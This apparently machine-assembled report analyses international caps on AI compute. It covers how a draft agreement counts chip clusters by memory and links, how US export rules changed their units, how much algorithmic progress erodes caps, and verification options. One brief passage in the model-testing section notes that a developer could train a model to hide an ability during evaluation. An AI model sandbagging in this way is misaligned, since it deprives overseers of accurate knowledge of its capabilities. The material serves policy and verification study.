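Suppose each conversation needs 1 GB of memory. After loading the 70 GB model, the H100 has room for 10 conversations and the H200 for 71. If each chip reads its entire memory for every round of tokens, the H100 produces at most about 420 tokens a second and the H200 about 2,400, nearly six times as many.

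That result depends heavily on the model's size. With a 35 GB model, the H100 would have room for 45 conversations and the H200's advantage would fall to less than twofold. Two H100s could also share the larger model. Memory is still a force multiplier for inference, and a cap in H100-equivalents would treat the two chips as equal in all of these cases.

### What the draft agreement counts

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants governments to stop the development of AI far more capable than humans. Their draft agreement is the most detailed of the proposals on hardware. It would require approval and monitoring for training above 10²² FLOP, ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and restrict some research.

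The draft limits how many chips a country can keep outside monitored facilities, not how many it may own. The unit is the *covered chip cluster*, a set of AI chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing capacity or more than 1,280 GB of memory, the total for 16 H100s. A government would have to move every such cluster to a declared site, or declare the site where it already was, and admit inspectors.

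Chips belong to the same cluster if they meet any one of three tests:

- They are in the same place.
- The links between their servers carry more than 25 Gbit/s in total.
- Their owner has networked them to work on a task together.

The memory limit can apply long before the computing limit, as the next table shows. The table includes Nvidia's H20, which has little arithmetic capacity but 96 GB of fast memory.

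| Chips in one place | H100-equivalents | Memory | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 16 | 1,280 GB | No, exactly at both limits |
| 9 H200s | 9 | 1,269 GB | No |
| 10 H200s | 10 | 1,410 GB | Yes, because of memory |
| 13 H20s | 1.9 | 1,248 GB | No |
| 14 H20s | 2.1 | 1,344 GB | Yes, because of memory |

The claim that compute caps overlook memory is false for this draft. Its memory limit reduces the maximum number of H20s an owner could keep in an unmonitored building from 106 to 13.

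Scher and colleagues write that they included memory to prevent illegal training spread over many small sites. They do not explain the mechanism in detail, but one likely reason is that each site would need to hold its own copy of the model. A common training method needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so 1,280 GB can hold a model of at most 80 billion parameters, while sixteen H200s could hold one of 141 billion.

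The limit covers the amount of memory but not its speed. This makes little difference for the chips in the table, since 16 H100s can read a total of 54 TB/s, 9 H200s 43 TB/s, and 13 H20s 52 TB/s. A future chip with a small amount of very fast memory could be harder to fit into this scheme. Scher and colleagues accept that memory matters but consider operations per second more important overall.

The threshold of 16 H100-equivalents was chosen to match the limits on training. At half their peak 8-bit speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Another aim was to leave hobbyists alone. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a home internet connection is usually slower than 25 Gbit/s.

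Governments would have to list the interconnects of their declared clusters, along with the type, number and location of the chips, and update the list at least every 90 days. Inspectors would also monitor factories that make high-bandwidth memory, the fast kind attached to AI chips. A technical body could propose new thresholds, but the United States and China could each veto them.

The draft agreement shows that a cap can include memory and interconnect, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that there is no political will for the agreement yet.

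### How American export rules changed their units

The US government has had to choose such units for its controls on chip sales to China, because officials must decide what makes a chip powerful. Unlike a cap, these controls mainly determine which chips need an export licence, not how many chips a country may have.

In October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted chips that met two thresholds, one for arithmetic and one of 600 GB/s for interconnect bandwidth. A chip had to meet both, so reducing either measure was enough to escape the rule. Nvidia responded with the A800, which had the same arithmetic speed as its restricted A100 chip but links of 400 GB/s instead of 600. It later made the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links.

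A year later the bureau dropped the interconnect threshold. National Law Review reported that a chip now needed a licence if it exceeded either the existing performance threshold or a new one for performance density. The change made the rule stricter, since slower interconnects no longer exempted the A800 and H800.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) also introduced a clearer score called *total processing performance*, or TPP. It multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number:

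TPP of an H100 = 989 × 16 = 15,824

The main threshold was a score of 4,800. On its own, this would have let a buyer replace one restricted chip with three that each scored 1,600. The law firms Squire Patton Boggs (2023) and Baker McKenzie both explained that performance density, the score divided by the chip's area, was meant to prevent this. A chip scoring 1,600 needed a licence if its density was at least 5.92.

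The 2023 rule exempted chips scoring below 4,800 if their makers had not designed or marketed them for data centres. This resembles the Warsaw Pact's proposal to classify aircraft by mission, which NATO had called a hiding place. The bureau limited the risk by applying the rule to any chip scoring 4,800 or more, regardless of how its maker marketed it.

The new units still left out memory. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored only 2,368, about 15 per cent of the H100's score, and fell outside the 2023 rule. But its memory bandwidth was 4 TB/s, more than the H100's, so by the calculation used earlier it could produce up to 57 tokens a second from a 70 GB model, compared with up to 48 for the H100.

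In December 2024 American officials restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory itself. In April 2025 Nvidia told investors that it now needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. That summer the American government agreed to let H20 sales resume.

On 8 December 2025 President Donald Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to China, and AMD its MI325X, in exchange for a 25 per cent fee, according to JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January 2026. Under the revision, the bureau considers applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s, and normally refuses licences for chips that reach either limit.

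| Date | What officials measured | Role of links and memory |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Arithmetic and interconnect | Slow links exempted a chip |
| October 2023 | Arithmetic and performance density | None |
| December 2024 | High-bandwidth memory sold separately | Memory became a restricted item |
| April 2025 | Any chip matching the H20's memory or links | Either could make a licence necessary |
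| January 2026 | Arithmetic and memory bandwidth | Fast memory disqualified a chip from case-by-case review |

The 2022 and 2026 rules each set two thresholds. A chip escaped control in 2022 if it was below either one, but in 2026 it had to be below both to qualify for easier treatment, so a manufacturer could not make up for faster arithmetic by slowing the chip's links or memory. A compute cap with several measures would need a rule like the 2026 one, which the draft agreement also uses for computing and memory.

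Under the January 2026 rule, interconnect bandwidth became a figure that exporters had to report but that had no fixed limit, as with look-alike vehicles under the CFE Treaty. Applicants also had to state a chip's memory capacity, its peak power use and the two quantities that the rule did limit. An independent American laboratory had to test a sample from each shipment.

That rule also capped a company's exports of a chip model to China at half of its American sales of the same model, measured by total TPP. Since every chip of one model has the same TPP, this in effect limited the number of chips.

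An import tariff from the same month covers the H200 but not the H100, solely because of their memory bandwidth. EMSNow's *A Mixed Bag of Chips* reports that the tariff covers chips with a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 and memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 GB/s. Both chips fall within the TPP range, but only the H200 has enough bandwidth to be covered.

The export record partly supports the original objection, because each set of units left out something useful. But the bureau could correct an omission within a year or two because it did not need China's consent. Parties to a treaty would have to agree on each new unit.

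### Training that needs less communication

A limit on links works only as long as training needs fast links. Researchers have been looking for methods that let groups of chips exchange results less often. If the groups in the earlier example exchanged results once every 100 steps instead of at every step, chips with 25 Gbit/s links would spend 96 per cent of their time calculating, up from 18 per cent. At 1 Gbit/s, the figure would be 47 per cent.

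These percentages don't account for the fact that copies of a model that train separately can drift apart, in which case the combined model may learn less from the same amount of calculation. Google DeepMind researchers reported in 2023 that one such method matched ordinary training while communicating 500 times less, but their largest model had only 400 million parameters. It is less clear how well such methods work for the largest models.

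Engineers can also make better use of slow links without changing how often chips communicate. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, the chips whose links Nvidia had slowed to comply with the 2022 rule. DeepSeek reported arranging the work so that most communication took place while the chips were calculating. Working around the slower links probably took extra engineering effort.

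Developers could evade caps that apply only to large sites by splitting a training run across smaller ones. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that several sites with about 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large training run. They therefore recommend tracking chips instead of relying on finding secret data centres.

Koopmanschap and Barten reach a similar conclusion by considering the size of the buildings. Satellites can usually find a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents because of its cooling equipment, unless the owner takes care to hide it. A 12-metre shipping container can hold a site with 100. If small sites with ordinary connections can train advanced models together, inspectors have to look for containers as well as large data centres.

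The draft agreement counts chips that work on a task together as one cluster, even if their links are slower than 25 Gbit/s. But inspectors can establish that distant chips are working together only by learning what the chips are doing, whereas they can check the speed of a link from the equipment.

A much lower limit on links would be harder to get around. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links inside the group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow links would carry enough data for inference but not for training with other groups. Suppose a group produces 10,000 tokens a second and sends four bytes for each, or 40 kilobytes a second. Sending the 140 GB from the training example at that rate would take about 40 days. Exchanging results 100 or 500 times less often would not make up for such a slow link.

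The group would also have to be too small to break the cap alone. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 128 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about three months. Isolated groups of that size would be better suited to the higher training limits that Miotti and colleagues and Aguirre propose than to the limit in the draft agreement.

### Chips and command networks

Fast interconnect can increase what a fixed number of chips can do, somewhat as military command networks do for launchers. In the invented artillery example, faster communications multiplied the effect of 1,000 launchers by about 2.7. In both cases, faster communications help little if another part of the system is much slower.

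Better interconnect and memory can bring a chip closer to its peak speed but never above it. If chips normally run at 40 per cent of their peak during training, perfect interconnect and memory could increase their output by at most 2.5 times. Negotiators could allow for this by setting a cap as if every chip ran at its peak. The allowance would have to be much larger for inference, where chips can run at less than 1 per cent of their peak. A launcher has no comparable peak, because a new sensor or guided rocket can make it many times more effective than its designers expected.

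Links and memory are also physical parts that inspectors can measure. An inspector can count cables and switches, read their rated speeds and test them. High-bandwidth memory sits in the same package as the chip, so an owner cannot easily add more later. Koopmanschap and Barten note that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it. The CFE Treaty's inspectors had no comparable way to measure how quickly a headquarters passed a target to a battery.

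The value of a command network depends on how well its staff are trained and on enemy jamming, and armies try to keep both secret. A link in a data centre depends on neither, and chip manufacturers publish its speed because customers want to know it.

Software is as hard to inspect in a data centre as in a command truck. A new training program can let chips work together over links that were once too slow, without changing the cables. Inspectors could enforce physical limits on outside links, such as those Scher and Thiergart describe, without seeing the program.

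## How much can better algorithms add under a fixed compute cap?

Better training methods can produce a more capable model from the same number of operations. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP therefore allows more capable models each year, even if everybody obeys it. Researchers combine hardware and methods in a quantity called *effective compute*:

effective compute = physical computation × algorithmic efficiency

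*Algorithmic efficiency* measures how much less compute current methods need to reach a given capability than the methods of a chosen starting date. If developers now need a third of the FLOP they needed a year ago, efficiency has tripled, and a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP matches one of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP from a year ago. Despite its name, the measure also includes gains from better training data. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from the research institute Epoch AI, suggests that data may account for most of the gain.

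### Estimates of the yearly gain

For several years the standard figure was about threefold a year. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used results from more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. The tests measured how well a model predicts the next token of ordinary text. The analysis started from a known formula for the prediction error, or *loss*:

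L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

*N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the amount of training data, *E* is the error that no model can remove, and the other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues multiplied *N* and *D* by factors that grow each year, as if newer models were larger and had more data than they really did. They then estimated the yearly growth that best fitted the results. Training takes about 6*ND* operations, so this growth also gives the growth in effective compute.

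"Algorithmic progress in language models" found that the computation needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, which means it fell by a factor of 2.8 per year. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the halving time is roughly 5 to 14 months, equivalent to a yearly factor of 5.3 to 1.8. The estimate covers only *pre-training*, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out improvements from later stages, such as training a model to reason.

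A newer estimate is about sixfold. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 38 standard tests to place 179 models on one scale of capability. They related a model's capability *C* to its training computation *F*:

C = k log F + b

Here *k* is the amount by which extra computation raises capability, and *b* is the quality of the methods. They estimated *k* from three families of Meta's Llama models, since models in one family share the same methods and data. The average was 0.168. Using that value, they calculated *b* for other models and found that it rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable ones. The computation needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of:

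e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The result depends heavily on *k*. The Llama 2 family alone gives a fourfold yearly gain, Llama 3.1 gives a twentyfold gain, and the full range runs from no gain to fiftyfold.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, the institute behind the draft agreement, gives a much higher figure for catching up with a capability that somebody has already reached. For each of several scores on an index of ten tests, it tracks how the least training compute used for any model with that score fell between 2023 and 2025. The median fall across the scores was 16-fold a year, and the weighted average was about 60-fold.

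These figures are noisy. The yearly fall in required compute ranged from about twofold at one score to 30,000-fold at another, where the series began with Grok 3, which xAI had trained with an unusually large amount of compute. When *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* dropped Grok 3 and a large Llama model in reply to a critic, its median stayed at 16 and its weighted average fell to 44. The critic still thought the method unreliable, but forecast a fall of about 13-fold at one score over the following year. MIRI's overall estimate is 20-fold, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

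Catching up can be faster than moving ahead because developers can use a finished model to help train its successors. In *distillation*, they train a small model to imitate a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the larger model's capabilities with 3 per cent of the training computation. But distillation requires an existing model to imitate, and it mainly reduces the computation needed for capabilities that model already has. Under a cap, the range of 16 to 60 is therefore most relevant to how soon developers could match earlier, larger models. The lower estimates are a better guide to progress beyond that level.

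### How soon progress offsets a cap

Suppose an agreement cuts the largest permitted training run to a tenth of its previous size. If efficiency grows by a factor of *g* each year, the time needed to offset the cut is:

t = ln 10 ÷ ln g

At threefold a year, efficiency has risen ninefold after two years and tenfold after about 2.1.

| Yearly gain | Source | Tenfold cut offset after | Hundredfold cut offset after |
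|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 10 | Epoch AI's best guess | 1.0 year | 2.0 years |
| 16 | MIRI, median | 0.8 years | 1.7 years |
| 60 | MIRI, weighted average | 0.6 years | 1.1 years |

According to Scher and colleagues, DeepSeek trained its R1 model with about four times as much computation as their draft agreement would allow. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, developers could match R1 within the limit after about 15 months. If it increased sixfold each year, they would need about nine months.

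Alibaba has already made a similar jump. Its small model Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months after the much larger Qwen2.5-72B, did better on the tests. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* estimates that training the small model took about 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP, which is a tenth of what the larger one took and below the draft agreement's limit.

A cap still makes a large difference after algorithmic progress has offset the initial cut. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute used to train notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. If algorithmic efficiency also triples each year, effective compute grows about 12-fold a year without a cap. After 2.1 years, an uncapped developer would have about 190 times its original effective compute, while a developer capped at a tenth of its original compute would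 only have regained its original level. A cap can therefore slow the race considerably, but it can only delay a particular capability.

All these calculations assume that the cap leaves the rate of algorithmic progress unchanged.

### Would a cap slow the research?

Researchers need chips to test new ideas, so a cap might slow the search for better algorithms. To examine this, Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 innovations used in pre-training two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He found the paper that introduced each one and, where it gave enough detail, estimated the total FLOP of its experiments and the speed of the hardware.

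One of the 36 is the Transformer, the network design behind most current language models. Its inventors used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, on eight older Nvidia chips that together had less than a tenth of the speed of one H100. A single H100 running at 40 per cent of its peak speed could repeat all their experiments in little more than a day. Other innovations needed many chips but very little computation. ZeRO, a method of splitting a model's memory needs across chips, required chips with a combined speed about 50 times that of an H100, but only for brief tests.

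Barnett found that a cap of eight H100s would have excluded only about half of the innovations, as would a cap on total operations set at the amount OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. He concluded that caps alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. The draft agreement's limit for unmonitored chips is 16 H100s, twice the hardware cap he considered.

Losing half of the innovations could still slow progress. If they had all contributed equally, a threefold yearly gain in efficiency would have fallen to about 1.7-fold (√3), and offsetting a tenfold cut in compute would have taken 4.2 years instead of 2.1. But some innovations contribute far more than others, and Barnett did not measure each one's contribution.

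His method also leaves out some of the computation behind each innovation. Papers often don't report failed experiments, and he did not count later studies that confirmed an idea at a larger scale. But researchers under a cap could run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones sooner or use their chips for longer. The sample excludes the unpublished methods of companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and all work on later stages of training.

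Experiments are also getting larger. The compute used for each innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that needed almost none. The speed of the hardware grew 2.1-fold a year. If those trends continue to 2028, the median innovation will use about 1,000 H100s, and the median among those that need substantial compute will take 10²⁴ FLOP. Barnett thinks caps at those levels might slow progress, even though they would be 10 to 100 times lower than the resources used for the leading models of 2025.

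### Do the gains depend on scale?

A cap could also reduce the benefit of a known algorithm if that benefit grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained small language models with and without various innovations. Most of the innovations reduced the computation needed by about the same proportion at every scale tested, and together these reduced it less than tenfold. But the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, an older network design, grew with scale. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less computation than the LSTM to reach one level of performance and 29 times less to reach a higher one.

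Extrapolating these results to the scale of notable models in 2023, about 10²² FLOP, gives an estimated total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012, or 2.1-fold a year. The switch to the Transformer and a better rule for dividing computation between model size and data account for 88 per cent of that gain on a logarithmic scale. For a developer using only 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain over a similar period might have been just 20-fold.

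Some measured progress may therefore come from using the same algorithm with more computation. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of *mixture-of-experts* models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. If developers train such models with more computation every year, the models' efficiency relative to LSTMs rises by about 63 per cent a year, while their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at about twofold. If a cap stopped the computation from growing, the annual gain relative to LSTMs would fall to zero.

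This is compatible with Barnett's finding. The Transformer's inventors needed few chips to develop it, but later developers needed many more to get most of its benefit. Gundlach and colleagues add that a cap could keep developers from noticing good ideas, because a design that excels at large scale may look unremarkable in a small test.

Their own experiments were small, however. The largest Transformer had 29 million parameters, and the LSTM extrapolation spans about five orders of magnitude. They did not test changes in training data or innovations after 2023. Epoch AI notes that models recently improved during a year when training compute grew little, and thinks better data is the more likely reason.

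Ho and colleagues assumed in 2025 that the rate of progress was the same at every scale, because they had too little data to test this. Their estimate comes from a period when computation was growing quickly, so it may be too high for a developer under a fixed cap, though nobody has measured by how much.

### More computation after training

A model can give better answers without any change to its parameters if it does more calculation for each question. A *reasoning model* does this by writing out intermediate steps before it answers. Each step becomes input for the later ones, so the model can divide a problem into parts, check a result and try another approach.

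A developer can also let a model try several times. Suppose it solves a certain problem in 10 per cent of attempts, and a separate program can recognise a correct solution. The chance that at least one of *n* independent attempts succeeds is:

1 − 0.9ⁿ

If a model has a 10 per cent chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is 65 per cent in ten attempts and 99 per cent in 44. Repeated attempts help less if the model keeps making the same mistake or if nobody can tell which answer is right.

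Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models improved on some science and mathematics tests by as much as they would have with roughly ten times more training computation. On those tests, that gain alone would offset a tenfold cut in training computation. But the developer has to spend more on computation every time someone uses the model. Alibaba's Qwen3 model costs about as much per token as its larger predecessor but uses many more tokens, so its answers are more expensive.

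*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* treats this cost as a minor concern when the danger is a single harmful act. It cites an experiment in which language models developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each. The critic replied that the cost does matter for economically useful tasks at the limit of what models can do.

A limit on chips covers this calculation, unlike a limit on training FLOP, but it can still allow a great deal of reasoning. At the 420 tokens a second worked out earlier for one H100 and a 70 GB model, 16 H100s could produce about 58,000 answers of 10,000 tokens per day. Running models is also becoming more efficient. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post revised in February 2026, cites an estimate from another study by Gundlach and colleagues that this algorithmic gain is about threefold a year.

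### Lower the threshold each year

Hausenloy and colleagues proposed lowering the limit on training as algorithms improve. To keep effective compute constant, governments would have to divide the limit each year by that year's gain in algorithmic efficiency.

| Years after the agreement | Limit if efficiency triples each year | Limit if it rises sixfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP |
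| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP | 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² FLOP | 4.6 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²¹ FLOP | 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP |

If algorithms become three times more efficient each year for five years, the 16 H100s that the draft agreement leaves unmonitored could break the limit in about three days, or in about two hours if the yearly gain is sixfold. Inspectors would have to look for ever smaller groups of chips, including many that belong to universities and hobbyists. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that a compute threshold may become unworkable as advanced models get cheaper.

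Governments would also have to agree on the rate. If they cut the limit threefold a year while efficiency rose sixfold, the effective compute they allowed would double every year. If efficiency rose less than threefold, they would tighten the limit more than they intended. Published estimates differ so much that each government could find one to support its preferred limit.

### Restrict the research

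Scher and colleagues would ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes their proposed agreement harder to verify. Inspectors would rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers. Hausenloy and colleagues propose a single international laboratory that would divide its scientists into separate groups, check their backgrounds and monitor their lifestyles. Scientists who revealed classified work could go to prison.

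Such a ban would be much harder to verify than a cap on large data centres. If half of the innovations in Barnett's sample needed no more than eight H100s, a forbidden project could fit in an ordinary office. Hausenloy and colleagues argue that governments can keep secrets, citing the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 people at its peak. By the same reasoning, a government could also hide a banned research programme, although Soviet spies did learn about the Manhattan Project.

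Inspectors might have to read code and laboratory notes to tell permitted from forbidden research, which could expose commercial or military secrets. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information and that their agreement could enable some authoritarian abuse. They still consider the agreement safer than a race to superintelligence.

The ban would also restrict scientific freedom more directly than a limit on equipment, because it could cover publications and conversations. A faster way to train a language model may also be useful in medicine or climate research, so officials would often have to decide whether ordinary computer science was forbidden. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that central control could limit innovation and that varied research groups would probably make faster progress on safety. Barnett accepts that restrictions would delay the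 benefits of AI as well as its risks, but thinks some delay is probably worthwhile.

### Test what models can do

Governments could instead limit what a model can do, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. In a test, a dangerous ability would count the same whether it came from more chips, better data or a new algorithm.

Scher and Thiergart describe how two countries might test each other's models. A protected area of a chip would run only programs that both had approved, so neither would see the other's secrets. Inspectors would also check that the model they tested was the one in use. But current chips may not be secure enough against a well-equipped government, and the science of testing models is still young.

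As with quality scores for tanks, each government would want its own models to score low. A developer could train a model to hide an ability during the test. The result would also depend on how long the model could reason and which tools it could use, so inspectors would have to settle those conditions in advance. More fundamentally, Hausenloy and colleagues object that testing a finished model is too late if the model's abilities improve rapidly during training.

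### Algorithms and guided munitions

A better algorithm, like a guided rocket, gets more out of each counted item. But an army has to buy every guided rocket and can fire it only once, while a developer can copy an algorithm at almost no cost and keep using it on every suitable chip. Russia's glide-bomb kits were cheap, but each bomb still needed its own kit.

Algorithms can also spread quickly through published papers, employees who change jobs and rivals who work out how a method works. If two countries have equal numbers of chips and both adopt a method three times as efficient, neither gains an advantage. This spread would help an agreement that aims mainly to preserve a balance between its members, but it would weaken one that aims to keep everyone below a dangerous level of capability, because all of them would move closer to that level.

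Better algorithms do not spread automatically. Epoch AI notes that some laboratories have better algorithms and data than others. A method that one country kept secret could give it a lead under equal caps, as electronics did for NATO. Even a published algorithm may help a small laboratory much less than a country with large data centres, if Gundlach and colleagues are right. A country outside the agreement could use the algorithm with as many chips as it could obtain.
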